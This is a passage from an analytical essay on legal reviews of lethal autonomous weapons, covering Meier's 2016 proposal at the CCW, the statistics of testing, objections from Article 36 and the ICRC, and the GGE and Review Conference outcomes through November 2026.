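Under the 2023 rules, the Army would need new approvals before using the desert drone in a city, since the surroundings would be substantially different. The 2012 version required commanders to use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, but it had no explicit rule about new surroundings.

### Ten thousand or ten million tests

A questioner at Sanremo asked how reviewers could assess an autonomous weapon when they did not know what was going to happen. Meier called this "a valid concern and a struggle". He said the armed forces test a rifle a certain number of times, but asked of a computerised weapon, "do you do 10 thousand or 10 million tests?" He said engineers were looking for ways to test such weapons properly.

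Some simple statistics show how much the choice matters. The calculation is only an illustration using Meier's two numbers, and is not part of the American procedure. Suppose the drone attacks the wrong thing with probability *p* each time, and that the tests are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* tests without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

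(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of at least one wrong attack in 1,000 uses, at that rate | Time needed at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.03% | about 26% | 1 week |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | about 0.03% | 19 years |

The risk could therefore still be serious after ten thousand perfect tests if the Army used the drone often. Ten million live tests would hardly be possible, so most would have to be simulations, and the result would be only as reliable as those simulations.

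The calculation also fails if the tests do not resemble the weapon's actual use. Suppose the drone always makes a mistake in one situation that never occurs in the desert tests but makes up 1% of its encounters in a city. Its failure rate in the city is then at least 1%, more than 30 times the upper bound from 10,000 perfect tests. Even 10 million desert tests would not reveal the problem. Repeating the same 100 scenarios would not help much either, because those runs are not independent. An enemy will also look for situations in which the drone fails and create them. The Directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can include only the tricks they think of.

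Software updates add another difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department has to test a system again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. The 2023 requirement for quick reprogramming is sensible, since it lets programmers correct a dangerous fault. But each correction makes the weapon partly new, so the old test results are weaker evidence about it. The Directive sets no required number of tests or maximum failure rate, although the 2023 version has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

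### Why a review seldom ends in rejection

Another questioner at Sanremo asked whether a review had ever led a government to modify or abandon a weapon. Meier did not name a case. He answered that American lawyers would be doing their clients a disservice if they found a weapon unlawful only after the government had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on it. The process brings specialists together early so that they can resolve problems before the final review. Cathcart, the Canadian military lawyer, said that lawyers in his country similarly tell developers what the law requires, with the aim of never having to reject a weapon.

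This is a reasonable explanation. A lawyer who persuades engineers to change a design early does more good than one who rejects the finished weapon years later, and no rejection will appear in the records. But a lawyer who has worked with the developers for years may find it harder to reject the weapon at the end, particularly after so much money has been spent.

A low rejection rate could mean that lawyers solve problems early or that they approve too much. To tell which, outsiders would need examples of designs that changed because of a review, and Meier gave none. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive to specific weapons.

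## The 2016 proposal for a shared document, the objections and the outcome

### Meier's statement of 11 April 2016

In his opening statement, Meier asked the Fifth Review Conference, due that December, to begin work on a "non-legally binding outcome document" describing a comprehensive weapons review. It would set out policy, technical, legal and operational best practices that states "could consider using" if they decided to develop LAWS or any other weapon with advanced technology. The work would be an interim step within a wider mandate on LAWS. Meier said the document would not endorse developing LAWS.

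He argued that delegations had shown a steady interest in reviews, and that a shared document would help a state considering a new weapon to examine it thoroughly and would make reviews better and more consistent from country to country. He said the CCW could also take this concrete step soon, while states were still working out what they meant by LAWS.

The point about timing is the best of these. Meier said some delegations used the term for machines that could teach themselves, while others used it broadly enough to include fairly simple computerised weapons already in service. Work on a guide to reviewing all advanced weapons could go ahead without agreement on what the term meant. The consistency he wanted "by all States" is harder to achieve with a voluntary document.

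The proposal had become broader since November 2014, and both the wider scope and the assurance about endorsement dated from 2015. The Review Conference would now only start work on a document instead of adopting one, and Meier no longer gave a date for finishing it. The proposal was probably less ambitious because the parties had twice left the idea out of a mandate.

The CCW's Fourth Review Conference had already urged states in 2011 to review their weapons. The American document would have added advice on how to conduct the reviews.

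### The case against relying on reviews

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, wanted more states to conduct them. But it argued in a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting that reviews were not enough to deal with LAWS.

One problem was secrecy, since no state has to publish a review or even disclose that one is taking place. Other governments have no formal way to comment, and no international body checks that states comply with the duty. The group also pointed to a lack of evidence that reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. Six states, including the United States and Russia, had outlined their procedures in the talks, but states had mostly not offered to share the results. A document describing best practices would have provided more information about procedures but left the results secret.

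Another problem was that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process, in a convention that now has 128 parties. A guide would have helped most with this problem, since a small defence ministry could have used it to set up a process from nothing. The group answered that building this capacity worldwide would take a long time, and that the secrecy of reviews would make progress hard to measure. It also noted in its paper that known review teams were small and made up mostly of lawyers, who might not understand a highly complex system. Meier's proposal dealt with that better than an ordinary legal review would, because it included technical and operational checks.

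States also reviewed weapons against different standards. Some considered human rights law or possible future changes in the law, and others did not. A guide could not make states apply treaties they had not joined.

The group argued mainly that reviewers have no common standard to apply, because international law contains no agreed rule on how much human control an attack requires. Lawyers in two countries might agree on how often a particular drone misidentifies a target, but one might think an operator has to confirm each target, while the other thinks it is enough that a commander chose the area and the time. Both could follow the same guide faithfully and still reach opposite conclusions. More testing would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much control the law requires.

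A reviewer also looks at one weapon at a time, while the group worried about control shifting from people to machines across many weapons. Each approval could become a precedent for the next, and a government might end up with a collection of weapons that it would never have approved as a whole.

These arguments show that a guide would not have been enough, but Meier had not claimed it would be. The group also accepted that reviews would still matter under a treaty, and thought clear international rules would make them more consistent. Much of the dispute was therefore about what to do first. The group expected work on reviews to divert time and resources from a collective agreement, a reasonable worry when CCW meetings on LAWS took up five days a year. It wanted the CCW to discuss reviews separately, for all weapons.

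The ICRC took a position between the two. Article 36 reported that in November 2015 the ICRC welcomed the attention to reviews but told the CCW parties that they could not leave the role of humans in the use of force "solely" to national reviews. It wanted them to seek common ground on the limits of autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. The word "solely" leaves room for a document like Meier's as one part of the work. But the ICRC also wanted states to share what they had learned from reviewing existing weapons with some autonomy, which Meier still placed outside the talks.

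### Moyes and Meier at Sanremo

Moyes, whose group had published the briefing paper, raised a related objection on the panel at Sanremo that September. He said a review tests a weapon's legality in the abstract, so a lawyer can find that some lawful use exists without learning much about the attacks soldiers will carry out. Meier replied that American lawyers review a weapon again if someone modifies it.

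The reply meets one real concern. A new review after each important change keeps the legal opinion close to the weapon actually in use.

Requiring a new review when a weapon is modified only partly answers Moyes. An unmodified drone could move from a desert to a city without a new review, and new evidence about an old design would not trigger one either. The ICRC had recommended that states reopen a review if such evidence emerges after they deploy a weapon, and the briefing paper drew a similar lesson from the regulation of medicines and pesticides. Meier could have given a stronger answer by citing the realistic tests and restrictions on use that are also part of the American process.

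The reply does not answer the other objections. A state can keep a second review as secret as the first, a second review does not solve the problem of states that conduct none, and the reviewing lawyer still has no agreed standard of human control to apply.

### From the GGE to the draft articles, 2016 to 2024

In December 2016 the Review Conference set up the GGE, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The experts' meeting in April had recommended this. The campaign got the more formal body it had wanted, though without a mandate to negotiate a ban. The GGE did not produce the separate guide that Meier had proposed.

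Some of what such a guide might have contained became available elsewhere. In 2017 the Defense Department described each service's legal reviews in its reply to SIPRI's questionnaire. Any state could have described its own reviews without waiting for a consensus in Geneva.

In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles. Under principle (e), which covers weapons reviews, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The wording is close to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, so it added little to what states already had to do, and it contains no advice on testing, training or the expertise a reviewer needs. The principle was easy to agree on because it begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", which allowed a state outside the Protocol to accept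 it without taking on a new duty.

The US delegation meanwhile put more emphasis on what autonomy could achieve. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), its statement on the group's options, it called using the technology for humanitarian and security benefits one of the principal challenges. On this view, a good review has to consider whether autonomy would make a weapon more accurate, as well as what could go wrong. That is sensible if reviewers have evidence of the benefit, but they should not excuse weak test results because they hope for better accuracy.

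By 2024 the main American proposal was about the law itself. The United States told the United Nations that IHL already supplied the prohibitions and regulations that apply to LAWS, and that states should work out in detail how to apply and implement them. It pointed to draft articles it had submitted with other governments. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten sponsors, among them Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom sponsored the articles although it had doubted in 2015 that more guidelines on reviews would be useful.

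Australia took up the practical side of the old proposal by convening expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Government experts described their own countries' practice at these meetings. This resembles what Meier had wanted, except that the meetings are voluntary and do not need the consent of every CCW party. However, they mainly reach states that already take reviews seriously.

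### The GGE's 2025 draft and 2026 report

Much of the comprehensive review reappeared in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December on which the group had found provisional consensus. Under the draft, states should:

- conduct legal reviews of LAWS, and exchange their practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy;
- review later changes that significantly affect how a system finds and attacks targets, or its expected effects;
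- test systems, including in realistic simulations, and train operators and commanders;
- reduce unintended bias, including in data, and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily.

The draft introduced these measures as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states, and that the phrase gave the whole list less weight than the rest of the text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also asked the GGE to delete it. The phrase was misleading for parties to Additional Protocol I, but deleting it would not have settled whether states outside the protocol have the same duty.

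States' differing obligations were still a problem in the last week of the talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the US delegation's first reaction to a revised draft on 3 September. The delegation wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle. It also noted that the states taking part had joined different treaties.

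The next day Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used the word "must". According to the United Nations transcript, it accepted "must" only as a reference to each state's existing obligations. On this reading, the stronger verb may not have created any new duties, and the American position that Article 36 does not bind the United States is also preserved.

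The GGE adopted its report by consensus that evening. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument should be binding. It leaves out legal reviews of modified systems, which Meier had relied on in 2016. France told a preparatory meeting the following week that these reviews and technical details of testing were among the missing elements, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The US delegation said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Neither delegation named the states that had objected. The United States already had its own rule on reviewing modifications in the 2023 Directive.

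Another reported deletion is harder to reconcile with Meier's account, because he had made reliability and predictability a precondition of the legal review. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed a report that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement to operate the systems in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The report relied on anonymous sources. Austria complained openly at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. The US delegation may have considered the requirement good policy without accepting it as a statement of law, which would fit its remarks of 3 September.

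The report contained the shared description of LAWS that the 2016 talks had lacked. The description covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The ICRC (2026) had called the version in the July draft workable and principled. The Chair explained that choosing a category of targets does not exclude a weapon from the description, but choosing a particular formation can. The 2023 Directive makes almost the same distinction.

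The new description may create its own problem for reviewers. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari noted that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Without that condition, a sensor or data-processing system might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can feed information into an attack, and a state might have to review it. The Chair thought the meaning had not really changed. If Sari is right, a reviewer could face a network whose parts combine differently from one attack to the next, and could hardly test every combination.

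### The Review Conference of November 2026

The American request had also become more modest. According to the United Nations transcript, the US delegation at the preparatory meeting asked for "voluntary exchanges among states" on how they implement their IHL obligations for LAWS. It thought these exchanges would inform work on an instrument and would themselves build confidence. India also wanted states to exchange best practices. An exchange would be easier to start than the document proposed in 2016, but it would not necessarily produce common guidance for states that did not take part.

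The US delegation wanted a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and perhaps separate groups for legal and technical questions. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted negotiations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September report left out some of the progress but gave states enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

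The Seventh Review Conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority first backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. During the week, "protocol" became "instrument". Russia reportedly refused to accept "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared from the text at about 3:30 a.m. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

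Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both governments. He is much more specific about Russia and reports its objections to particular words. He says the United States helped weaken the text but does not identify an American objection to the final wording. But the result suits the position the US delegation had taken since 2014, because the work continues in the CCW and any binding rule still needs American consent.

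The future instrument could include a duty to review weapons, voluntary guidance like Meier's, or neither. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW could specify how much human control its members' reviewers should require. The United States and Russia would probably not join it, so their reviewers would keep using national standards.
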